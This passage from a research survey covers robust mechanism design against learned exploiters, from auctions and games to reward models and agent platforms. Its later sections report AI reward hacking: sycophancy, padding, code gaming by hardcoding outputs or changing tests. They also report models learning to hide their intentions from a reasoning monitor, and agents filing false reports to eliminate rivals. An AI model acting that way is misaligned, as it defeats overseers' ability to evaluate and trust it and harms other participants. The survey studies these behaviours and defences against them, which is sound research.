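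They trained six networks of each kind on reserves up to 8 and tested them on reserves up to 15. For each network, they selected candidate equilibria with a predicted regret of at most 0.01, then used more detailed simulations to confirm or reject them.

| Average per network | Ex ante | Interim |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed equilibria rejected, reserves up to 8 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Proposed equilibria rejected, reserves above 8 | 43.7% | 1.9% |
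| Settings above 8 with no confirmed equilibrium, out of 140 | 69 | 2 |

Within the range of reserves used in training, the interim and ex ante networks were equally reliable. Above that range, the ex ante networks were wrong almost half the time. At high reserves, only bidders with a high enough quality and value can take part, and those few can earn a lot by bidding below their value. The interim networks seem to have learned this relationship, whereas the ex ante networks were trained only on averages. But when Gatchel and Wellman restricted training to reserves up to 4 or 5, both kinds extrapolated about equally well.

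This difference affected the choice of reserve. Revenue was highest on a plateau between reserves of about 6 and 8. With only the ex ante networks, a second peak near 11 remained possible because many settings there had no confirmed equilibrium, but the interim networks ruled it out. A designer who trusted the ex ante predictions without running the extra simulations could have chosen a reserve based on an equilibrium that didn't exist.

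### Which equilibrium?

When a game has several equilibria, the ranking of two rules may depend on which equilibrium the designer assumes. Suppose two agents review submissions, half of which are good. An honest review takes 0.2 units of effort and is always right. An agent can instead approve everything without looking, which takes no effort and is right half the time.

Under an agreement rule, each agent earns 1 if the two reports match. If both review honestly, each earns 0.8, and an agent that switches to approving everything gets 0.5. If both approve everything, each earns 1, and an agent that switches to honest reviews gets 0.3. Both outcomes are equilibria, and there is a third in which each agent reviews honestly 70% of the time.

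Under a spot-check rule, the designer checks half of the submissions itself, at a cost of 0.5 each, and pays each agent 1 unless a check proves its report wrong. An agent earns 0.8 by reviewing honestly and 0.75 by approving everything, whatever the other agent does, so both review honestly in the only equilibrium. The designer's value is defined as the share of correct reports minus the cost of its own checks.

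| Assumed equilibrium | Agreement rule | Spot-check rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the designer | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average of all equilibria | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Worst for the designer | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The software that finds equilibria can make this choice without the designer noticing. Gatchel and Wellman use replicator dynamics, a procedure that gradually shifts weight towards strategies that earn more than average. In the example, it ends at honest reviews if more than 70% of reviews are honest at the start, and at blanket approval if fewer are. A designer would therefore score the agreement rule at 0.5 when starting from an even split, but at 1 when starting from 80% honest reviews.

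In the search auction, too, neighbouring reserves sometimes led to different equilibria, which made revenue appear to jump. Gatchel and Wellman found that they could not rely on the first equilibrium the solver returned, so they ran the solver from several starting points and averaged revenue over all the confirmed equilibria. Networks trained on different data also found different valid equilibria, so Gatchel and Wellman suggest pooling the results of several networks.

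The automated search by Vorobeychik and colleagues used a single equilibrium for each rule. They mention the usual justification, that the designer can recommend an equilibrium and no participant then has a reason to deviate. This holds only for agents that deviate one at a time. Under the agreement rule, both agents earn more from blanket approval than from honest reviews, so agents that can coordinate have a reason to ignore a recommendation to review honestly. For a rule that has to withstand exploiters, the worst equilibrium is a safer basis for comparison, although the solver may not have found it.

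### Testing every rule against the same strategies

Suppose two designers search separately for a rule that stops the three cheats. The first designer's exploiters find A and B, so the final rule blocks those. The second's find A and C, and the final rule blocks those instead. Each designer measures a regret of 0. If they pool their exploiters, both rules turn out to have a hole, and one is worse than the other:

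| Rule | Regret against its own search's exploiters | Regret against the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks A and B | 0 | 0.1 |
| Blocks A and C | 0 | 0.2 |
| Random audit, q = 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

Scores from separate searches aren't comparable, because a rule can score well just by facing weak exploiters. Pooling the exploiters from all the searches gives every rule the same opponents. Apart from sampling error, pooling also can't lower the measured regret of a given behaviour, because adding strategies only adds ways to gain.

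The equilibrium may change as strategies are added, though, and the new one can be worse. Wellman and colleagues give a game with four strategies in which adding them one by one produces equilibria with true regrets of 3, 4, 5 and finally 0. The ranking of two rules could therefore depend on when each search stopped. The survey also cites advice from Wang and colleagues to use the same solver throughout when comparing sets of strategies. It makes sense to compare rules using the same solver too, and from the same starting points.

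A full table for the pool can be very large. With six agents, ten strategies make 5,005 combinations and twenty make 177,100, so merging two lists of ten makes the table about 35 times as big. A first test that needs fewer estimates is to keep the other agents at the equilibrium already found and let one agent try each new strategy. In a game where all agents are alike, this takes only ten new estimates per rule. If no new strategy improves that agent's payoff, the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, although the pool may have created others. If one does, the designer has to solve the game again.

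Gatchel and Wellman ran a test of this kind on their best reserves. They divided bidders into five equal groups by the highest quality-adjusted bid they could afford, and used the interim network to choose the best of the ten original strategies for each group. They built this combined strategy without new simulations, yet it gained more than 0.01 against the equilibria they had confirmed earlier. Those equilibria had passed every test against the original ten strategies, so they failed only because the list was limited. In an earlier version of the paper, Gatchel and Wellman (2025) added such strategies to the model and solved it again. After only a couple of rounds, the revised model led to design choices that improved revenue.

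The source of the pooled strategies also matters. Two runs of the same learning algorithm are likely to miss many of the same exploits, so merging their exploiters may add little. Jordan and colleagues used programs submitted to the 2005 and 2006 supply-chain tournaments. Competing teams wrote these programs, which makes it less likely that they all overlooked the same strategy.

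## What does it prove when the exploiters find nothing?

Gatchel and Wellman's best auction settings passed every test against ten strategies, then failed against a combination of those same strategies. Any search that finds no exploit leaves this possibility open. How much it matters depends on the difference between the best exploit found and the best one that exists:

true regret = measured regret + search gap.

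The designer knows only the measured regret. The search gap can have three causes:

- The exploiter can't express the best exploit. For example, a poker program that can only fold, call, bet the pot or go all in will never make a small bet.
- The exploiter could express it, but its training settles on something worse, however long it runs.
- The training would get there, but it stops too early or lacks information, such as the source code of a checker.

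To make this precise, let G be the largest gain available within a set of strategies. Call a strategy reachable if the training would find it with full information and unlimited time. Then

search gap = [G(all) − G(expressible)] + [G(expressible) − G(reachable)] + [G(reachable) − G(found)].

No bracket can be negative, because each set contains the next. More computing time shrinks only the last bracket, so it would do little to help the exploiters find a cheat like C, which their training almost never reached.

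### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability is how much it loses to its worst-case opponent, compared with optimal play. Calculating this exactly requires covering every position, which is infeasible for no-limit Texas hold'em, with about 10^160 decision points. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead train an opponent against a fixed strategy, which turns the game into an ordinary learning problem for one agent. Their exploiter plans by simulating how the game might continue, and it can consult the fixed strategy while it plans. Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

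To see how tight this bound is, they tested it on simple poker strategies whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. They compared it with local best response, a handwritten method that looks one step ahead and assumes the opponent will always call.

| Strategy under test | Share of exploitability found by the trained opponent | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
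| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Play at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response did very well when its assumption was true, but it can't plan several steps ahead, which exploiting random play requires. The trained opponent had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Both methods give lower bounds, so a designer can run both and keep the higher figure, which here is never below 98.9%.

The chess experiment shows that a failed search can be misleading. The exploiter learned to beat an early version of a program modelled on AlphaZero, but made no progress against versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. But stronger opponents clearly existed, because even the finished program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

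In Go, the program under test beat two established programs in every game, but the exploiter still found a way to win. The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full, and the program then passed in a position it had wrongly evaluated as won. The exploit depended on automatic scoring that counted dead stones, which human players would have removed. The exploit took longer to learn when the program had more time to compute its moves. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring a strategy's strength by the amount of training needed to exploit it, which can still distinguish between two strategies that both eventually lose every game.

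### Robust up to a budget

In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*, Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018) define equilibrium in terms of what a limited search can find. A resource-bounded best response is the best strategy among those a player can compute. A pair of mixed strategies is a resource-bounded equilibrium if neither player gains by running its limited search once more. They prove that a method like double oracle has reached such an equilibrium when it stops, so the result is shown to be robust only against the search and budget that were used.

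Showing ordinary robustness also requires an upper limit, ε, on the search gap. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that if each player's search always comes within ε of the true best response, the result is also an ε-equilibrium of the full game. The search can't supply this limit, so the designer has to establish it in some other way.

They also warn that, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, a growing population doesn't guarantee a steadily better worst case.

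Their experiments used pairs of neural networks, in which a generator produces fake data and a classifier tries to tell it from real data. They attacked the finished pairs with new networks of several sizes. Small attackers could exploit an ordinarily trained pair, while even large ones gained almost nothing against a mixture built by the population method. Testing several sizes is more informative than a single attack because it shows whether extra resources still help the attacker. But the gain would also stay at zero if the attacker never won, as in the chess experiment.

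### Measuring the gap in learned auctions

Auctions are a good place to measure the search gap, because a bid is a short list of numbers and it is sometimes possible to compute the best one exactly. RegretNet, the system introduced in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, sells several items to several bidders. One neural network takes all the bids and outputs each bidder's chance of getting each item. Another sets the payments, as a fraction of what bidders say their share is worth to them, so honest bidders can't expect to lose by taking part. In simplified form, training maximises

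revenue − λ × regret − (ρ/2) × regret²,

where λ increases for as long as some regret remains.

To estimate regret, the system draws a set of true values v and looks for a false bid b that would earn a bidder more than honesty. It repeatedly moves b in the direction that raises the bidder's payoff u fastest:

b ← b + γ × (gradient of u with respect to b).

During training, the search takes 25 of these steps for each update of the networks. The final test takes 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and keeps the best result. The search can see the other bids and the inner workings of the auction, so a lack of information doesn't contribute to the gap here.

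With two bidders, two items and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, RegretNet raised 0.878 with a measured regret below 0.001, compared with 0.862 for the best auction from an established family in which honest bidding is exactly optimal. The paper also proves a limit on how far average regret for new bidders can exceed regret in the training sample. Like the sampling guarantees for simulated games, this limit doesn't account for profitable misreports that the search missed, because the proof assumes the sample's regret is the exact maximum.

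*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) replaced gradient ascent with an exact method. It rebuilt RegretNet from parts whose output is piecewise linear (a different linear formula applies in each region of possible bids). An integer-programming solver can then find the best false bid and prove that no other does better. The average regret found by gradient search was only 53% to 84% of the certified average, although the two averages came from different samples. In one auction with two bidders and two items, gradient search found an average of 0.006, and the certified average was 0.011. A few cases had regret of around 0.1, well above the average.

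Each certificate covers every false bid that one bidder could make, but only for one set of true values. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues checked 1,000 sets for each of their main auctions. Even with two bidders and three items, each check took 161 seconds on average.

For larger auctions, *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* instead improves the starting points of the gradient search. It first finds the most profitable lie about each item separately, then starts from these lies and from a combination of them. On a small auction with two bidders and two items, this found a regret of 0.00071 in about a thousandth of the time that an exhaustive search of a fine grid of bids took to find 0.00072. The paper then recomputed the regret of several published systems:

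| System | Bidders × items | Reported regret (thousandths) | Recomputed regret (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 × 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| RegretNet | 5 × 10 | 4.72 | 5.25 |
| ALGnet | 3 × 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| RegretFormer | 2 × 2 | 0.04 | 18.31 |
| RegretFormer | 3 × 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 |

*Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) introduced RegretFormer, which, like ALGnet, builds on RegretNet. RegretNet's original figures mostly held up when recomputed, probably because its final test used so many starting points. RegretFormer's measured regret rose about 450-fold in the small auction and 70-fold in the large one. The recomputed figures for the large auctions are still only lower bounds.

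These results include examples of all three causes of a search gap. ALGnet's gap arose mainly because its search stopped too early. From 300 starting points, the search found a regret of 0.14 thousandths after 100 steps, 1.56 thousandths after the original 300 steps, and 4.67 thousandths after 2,000 steps.

A search that tries only some kinds of lies also misses some regret. If a bidder can lie about only one item at a time, the best lie against ALGnet gains 2.17 thousandths, less than half of the recomputed figure. Even so, this restricted search was enough to prove, in about five minutes, that the reported 1.56 was too low.

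Against RegretFormer, the search that used more computation found far less regret. With RegretNet's test settings, the search took two million gradient steps for each set of values and found a regret of 10.59 thousandths. With ALGnet's settings, it took only 90,000 steps, each a hundredth of the size, and found 144.02 thousandths. Against RegretNet itself, the search with smaller steps found less regret, 0.40 thousandths instead of 1.62. A designer who had compared the searches on only one of these systems could easily have picked the wrong one for the other.

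More worryingly, training may make profitable lies harder to find instead of making lies less profitable. Measured regret equals true regret minus the search gap, so a penalty on measured regret falls just as much when the gap widens as when true regret shrinks. RegretFormer's results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because its original test used only one starting point and would have missed a lot of regret even if training had hidden none. The possibility is still a good reason to test a finished mechanism with a different kind of search from the one used in training.

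### A search that can't miss

Guo, Liu and Conitzer go further in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) and prove that honesty is optimal for every possible set of values. They study the sale of one item to bidders whose values are correlated. An allocation rule is monotone if a winner who raises its bid still wins. The economist Roger Myerson showed that honest bidding is optimal under a monotone rule if the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Checking that the rule is monotone is therefore enough, without searching for profitable lies one set of values at a time.

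One approach trains a very small neural network to choose the winner, then uses a solver to look for a violation anywhere in the continuous range of bids. Any violating bids it finds become new training examples. If further training doesn't remove every violation, a final repair raises the winner's price until the bidder would also win at every higher bid.

This is the familiar cycle of exploiting and repairing a rule, except that the exploiter can't miss anything. If the solver finds no violation, that proves there is none. In one set of comparisons, the resulting auctions still averaged revenue within 0.26% of an upper bound that honest auctions may be unable to reach. A version of RegretNet made exactly honest by the same techniques fell 2.7% short of that bound.

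But the network has to be small enough for the solver, and the monotonicity test works only for simple sales. Guo and colleagues extend the test to several identical items when each bidder wants just one. For different items, *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes GemNet, a method that offers each bidder a menu of bundles and prices that doesn't depend on its own bid. The bidder gets the entry it likes best, so it can't gain by misreporting its values. Prices have to be adjusted after training so that the bidders' choices never oversell an item, and this takes a lot of computation.

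### Building honesty into the rule

Another approach is to search only among rules that make honesty optimal for every agent. The best-known family is the affine maximisers. The designer gives each bidder i a positive weight w_i and each possible outcome a a bonus b(a), called a boost. The mechanism then picks the outcome with the highest score:

score(a) = Σ w_i × v_i(a) + b(a),

where v_i(a) is what bidder i says the outcome is worth. To set i's payment, let M be the highest score the mechanism could have reached without counting i's value, and let S be the chosen outcome's score, also without i's value. Bidder i pays (M − S) / w_i.

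An honest bidder's payoff is its value minus its payment, which works out as

(w_i × v_i(a) + S − M) / w_i.

The first two terms add up to the mechanism's score for the chosen outcome. M doesn't depend on i's bid, so bidder i does best when the mechanism maximises this score, which it already does when i bids honestly. A lie can only make the mechanism choose an outcome with a lower true score.

Suppose two bidders want one item, both weights are 1, and leaving the item unsold has a boost of 0.5. If the bids are 0.8 and 0.3, the first bidder wins and pays 0.5, so the boost acts as a minimum price. With no boosts, the rule is the second-price auction.

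Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2022), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, learn the boosts and the list of available outcomes by gradient ascent on revenue. False bids gain nothing at any setting of these parameters, so no exploiters are needed to search for them. Training therefore can't widen a gap between the gains exploiters find and the gains available.

Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson's auction gives up some revenue in exchange. With two bidders and two items, it raised 0.868, compared with RegretNet's 0.878. With three bidders and ten items, it raised 5.345, compared with 5.541 for RegretNet and 5.31 for selling each item separately. With five bidders and ten items, it never raised more than separate sales. They think RegretNet's remaining regret explains some of its advantage, but probably not most of it.

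Roberts' theorem (1979) partly explains this cost. If there are at least three outcomes and agents could value them in any way at all, every mechanism in which honesty is always optimal is an affine maximiser. The designer would then lose nothing by searching only this family. But bidders in an ordinary auction have more limited preferences. For example, they don't care which items their rivals receive. This allows other honest mechanisms, some of which probably raise more revenue.

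The guarantee also depends on assumptions that no search over false bids would test:

- Agents act alone. If two bidders value an item at 10 and 7, the winner of a second-price auction normally pays 7. If the other bidder agrees to bid 0, the winner pays nothing, and they have 7 to share. Regret is still zero, because its definition lets only one bidder change its bid at a time.
- The model describes what agents want. The proof takes a bidder's payoff to be its value minus its payment. A bidder who values the item at 7 and resents a rival who values it at 10 may prefer to bid 9, so that the rival pays 9. Bidders also need a way to state their real preferences, and the auctions of Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson can't express that two items are worth more together than separately.
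- The mechanism really finds the outcome with the highest score. This is easy with a short list of outcomes, but Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, apply the idea to long sequences of decisions, where finding the best plan is itself a hard problem. If the mechanism settles for a worse plan, a bidder may gain by lying to steer it towards a better one.

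### How much each guarantee covers

In a review of learned mechanisms, An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, compare methods by the strength of their guarantees. They note that even a stronger search for profitable lies depends on the class of attackers it uses. The guarantees fall into three groups:

| Guarantee | Examples | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
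|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over all strategies | Affine maximisers, Guo and colleagues' auctions | Any profitable lie by a single bidder | Collusion, wrongly modelled preferences, actions outside the model |
| Certificate over a finite set | Curry, Goldstein and colleagues' certificates | Any profitable lie above the certified amount, at the values checked | The same problems, plus all values not checked |
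| Failed search | RegretNet's gradient ascent, Timbers and colleagues' trained opponents | Exploits that this search would reliably find with this budget | Every other exploit |

Proofs and certificates hold against agents of any ability, as long as those agents stay within what the guarantee covers. That makes them especially valuable against future agents much stronger than today's exploiters.

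A certificate can still miss rare exceptions, like the sampled participation check described earlier. This risk is small if agents can't choose their circumstances, as bidders can't choose what an item is worth to them. It is larger for an automatic grader, because an agent may be able to steer its work towards the rare cases where cheating would benefit it.

How much a failed search proves depends on how often the search would find an exploit if one existed. Suppose a designer thinks there is an even chance that a rule contains an exploit, and the search would find it 80% of the time. After one failed search, the chance that an exploit exists drops to about 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance drops only to about 47%.

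Designers can estimate this success rate by running the search on mechanisms with known exploits, but the estimate may not hold for harder cases. Timbers and colleagues' method found at least 69% of the exploitability of simple poker strategies but found nothing against a chess program that Stockfish could hold off. A designer who relied on the poker results could declare a grader robust far too early.

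## What happens when reward models and platform rules face language-model exploiters?

A language model acts by writing text, which another model often scores. There are too many possible answers to search them all, as one could with the bids in a small auction, so a designer who wants to find bad answers with high scores needs an exploiter to write them.

Developers train the scoring model, called a reward model, on pairs of answers to the same prompt in which people have marked the better one. It learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train a second model, the policy, to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for writing too differently from before. The reward model is the mechanism, and the policy is its only follower. As the policy learns, it starts to write answers unlike any that people compared, and the reward model can be badly wrong about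 those.

### Training a reward model on answers that fool it

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an exploiter to find high-scoring bad answers. The hard part is telling which high-scoring answers are bad without asking a person each time, so they use a second reward model as a substitute. If the target model gives an answer the score R₁ and the second model gives it R₂, the exploiter earns

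R₁ − λR₂,

where λ is usually above 1. This applies only if R₁ beats the target model's average score for ordinary answers. Otherwise the exploiter earns less.

Their exploiter started from a model with 8 billion parameters and fooled three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion, in over 80% of attempts. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The researchers then added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies could train against the new reward models for three times as many steps without reward hacking.

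The attack's failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exploiter's own reward steers it away from flaws that both models share. When λ = 2, a bad answer that scores 2 from the target and −1 from the second model earns the exploiter 4. A bad answer that scores 2 from both models earns −2, less than the −0.5 earned by an ordinary answer that scores 0.5 from both. If people tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, both reward models probably learned that preference, and the exploiter's reward discourages it from exploiting the flaw.

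### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, replace the second reward model with a detector. In the first stage, a language model called the hacker learns to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small neural network, the auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations for each answer and estimates the probability A that the answer is genuine. The hacker earns

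R + 0.5 × log A,

minus a penalty for drift. An answer with A = 0.9 costs it only 0.05, while one with A = 0.2 costs it 0.80, so the hacker looks for exploits that the auditor misses.

The auditor needs examples of both kinds of answer. The answers that people preferred serve as genuine ones. The hacker's answers can't all serve as exploits, because some score well by being good. The method therefore gives each one a suspicion score,

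S = (1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the reward for the hacker's answer exceeds that of the preferred answer, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same internal direction as the preferred answer does. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1, the rejected one 0.5 and the hacker's 1.5, so that G = 1. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.1 and the hacker's answer is probably good. If C is 0.2, S is 0.8 and the answer is likely to be used as a training example of an exploit.

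There is only one hacker, so the closest thing to an exploiter population is a store of 1,000 old answers that fooled the auditor. Cutting the store to 250 answers raised cheating on coding tasks from 18.4% to 25.0%, but doubling it to 2,000 lowered the rate only to 18.1%.

In the second stage, the auditor stays fixed and a new policy trains on the reward R × A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. Those were the auditor's average estimates for 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost identically, at 0.91 and 0.89. (The formula needs positive rewards, since shrinking a negative one would make a suspect answer more attractive.)

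Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of reward hacking with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, length bias means padding answers, and code gaming means passing visible tests by hardcoding the expected outputs or changing the tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Held-out tests passed |
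|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a penalty for drift | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN (separates length from quality) | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| InFoRM (filters what the reward model learns) | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
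| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor lowers suspect rewards | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor brought sycophancy nearly back to its starting level and kept almost all of the gain in helpfulness. Code gaming fell by two thirds but was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

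Retraining the reward model on the same hacker's answers helped less than using the auditor. One possible reason is that the auditor had already been through many rounds against a hacker trying to evade it, while the retrained reward model had not. This is more likely than Beigi and colleagues' explanation, which is that retraining is a one-time fix the policy can eventually get around, whereas the auditor works throughout training. The auditor is frozen in the second stage, so the policy faces a fixed rule in both cases.

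They also argue that the frozen auditor is safe because an ordinary policy puts less pressure on it than the hacker did. The policy did learn more slowly, but its penalty for drift was half the hacker's, which left it freer to move toward unfamiliar outputs. Training a new hacker against the finished auditor would be a better test.

### Exploits spread further than detection does

Training a hacker only on code gaming also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. An exploiter trained on one weakness may therefore reveal others.

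Detection carried over well only between similar exploits. Given one genuine answer and one exploit, an auditor trained on sycophancy or length bias gave the genuine answer the higher rating 75% to 77% of the time when tested on the other. When either training or testing involved code, this fell to between 55% and 62%, and guessing would give 50%. The policies that trained under these auditors show the same pattern:

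| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length bias | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

One auditor can cover all three problems if it is trained on all three. The code results are probably a better indication of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of exploit, and on code it did little better than guessing.

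### Training on edited text

A cheaper approach is to edit existing text automatically instead of training a hacker. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply it to reward models and to two kinds of model that rank search results. They trained these models with several kinds of change:

- simple edits, such as swapping characters or repeating words
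- HotFlip swaps, which use the model's gradients to pick replacement words or word fragments that raise the score
- small shifts to the numbers that represent each word inside the model (a method called PGD)
- unrelated sentences inserted into the text
- paraphrases, which should score about the same as the original

Training penalises the model whenever simple edits, HotFlip swaps or inserted sentences raise a text's score above the original's. Paraphrasing gave little protection, so the combined method leaves it out.

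To test the reward models, the researchers edited rejected answers for up to 512 steps and counted how often the edited answer scored higher than the preferred one. They also inserted sentences into preferred answers and counted how often this raised the score.

| Attack | Success against the ordinary reward model | Success after combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| HotFlip swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% |
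| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Swaps suggested by a language model were the only attack in this table that training had not included, and their success rate hardly changed. The attack did become harder, taking 83 steps on average instead of 49. A step limit between those figures would have made the defence look much better, and Tamber and colleagues warn that small attack budgets make models seem more robust than they are.

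They then used the reward models to train policies. Policies drifted less from their starting point under the combined reward models than under the ordinary one. An AI judge preferred the answers of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way in about 46% of comparisons and those of its ordinary counterpart in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. This small but statistically significant improvement suggests less reward hacking, but the evidence is indirect because nobody counted exploits and the judge may also miss some. A more heavily trained version of the reward model predicted human preferences slightly worse than the ordinary one but still produced better policies, so the benefit seems to come from robustness and not just accuracy.

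### Exploits that are harder to see

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), raises the more basic objection that every repair to an evaluator changes what the policy trains against. The policy and evaluator may then settle into what the survey calls a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking", where the exploits continue but the evaluator no longer detects them.

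The three cheats show how this could happen. Suppose the auditor's rule lets through 80% of the reward for honest work and 5% for cheats A and B, but the auditor can't tell cheat C from honest work. Honest work earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, A and B lose money, and C earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The policy settles on C, and the auditor's records show no cheating. An auditor's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to its safety. Beigi and colleagues' auditor missed 5% to 9% of exploits in one test. If those misses are mostly one type of exploit, a policy can learn to use only that type, but it can't use misses that are scattered at random.

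The best evidence for the objection is a study by Baker and colleagues, described in a survey by Wang and colleagues. A monitor that read a coding model's written reasoning caught reward hacking more effectively than one that saw only the model's actions. But once training rewarded models for satisfying the monitor, they could learn to leave their intentions out of the written reasoning while still exploiting the tasks. The survey also reports that a model that supplies its own reward signal often does not become a reliable judge without outside data on human preferences.

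The auditor results are mixed on this point. The drop in sycophancy looks real, because researchers measured it on questions with known answers and could see when a model gave up a correct one. The coding results are harder to interpret, because gaming fell by 38.5 percentage points but the share of solutions that passed held-out tests rose by only 1.3 points. At least 43% of the final solutions neither passed those tests nor were classified as gaming by GPT-4. These may be honest failures, or they may game the visible tests in ways GPT-4 did not recognise.

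The objection is much weaker when cheating always leaves a trace. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model could collect the reward without solving the task only by tampering with a file, which a simple file comparison detects. A penalty for detected tampering cut hacking below 20% while performance on the real task kept improving. A policy can't learn to evade this check and still cheat, because cheating requires changing the file. No such check exists for flattery or padding, so a designer has to rely on a learned detector that the policy may be able to fool.

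### When agents can report one another

On a shared platform, agents can also exploit the rules meant to catch misbehaviour. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulate three settings for 15 rounds each: marketing agents competing for engagement on social media, chatbots competing for users' votes, and fishing companies sharing a lake whose fish population can collapse if they overfish. Agents must follow written norms, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and can report others for breaking them. An agent that the platform removes earns nothing more.

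Half of the agents in each simulation were bad. One type was a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. The other three types were ordinary models that were prompted to win at all costs, given hints about abusing the reports, or openly instructed to abuse them.

Under the simplest rule, any report removed its target. The fine-tuned agents worked out on their own that they could report innocent rivals, and one wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

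The prompted agents were a poor substitute for the fine-tuned ones. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they filed false reports about as often as the fine-tuned agents only when the prompt hinted at doing so. In the fishing simulation, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because removing overfishers protected their own catch. Agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed so many false reports there that the simulation collapsed within three rounds. A designer who tested only with prompted exploiters would have underestimated false reporting in the first two simulations and overestimated it in the third.

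### Penalties that escalate

Ye and Steinhardt then designed four stronger rules. All of them use a small language model to check reports before removing anyone:

- Checked removes an agent if the check confirms a report against it.
- Backfire also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.
- RepVote gives each reporter a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), where v counts its confirmed reports and f its rejected ones. Reputations of those who report an agent add up, and a check takes place once the total reaches 2/3, the reputation of a newcomer.
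- EscRepVote replaces f with 3 × f(f + 1)/2, so that each rejected report costs more than the last.

| Confirmed reports | Rejected reports | RepVote reputation | EscRepVote reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 190 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Under RepVote, an agent can file one false report for every two accurate ones indefinitely and still trigger checks on its own. Out of 300 reports, 100 could be false, compared with only 9 under EscRepVote. But the last row shows that under EscRepVote, a reporter who is right 95% of the time also ends up below 2/3, so even careful reporters would gradually lose influence on a long-running platform. That hardly matters in 15 rounds, but a real platform would probably need to let old mistakes expire.

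The study compares the share of norm-breaking agents that each rule removes with the share of compliant agents it removes. A score of 1 means the rule does no better than removing agents at random. A rule that always removes norm-breakers at three times the rate of compliant agents scores 3.

| Rule | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse reports | Worst of 12 cases |
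|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 | 1.77 |

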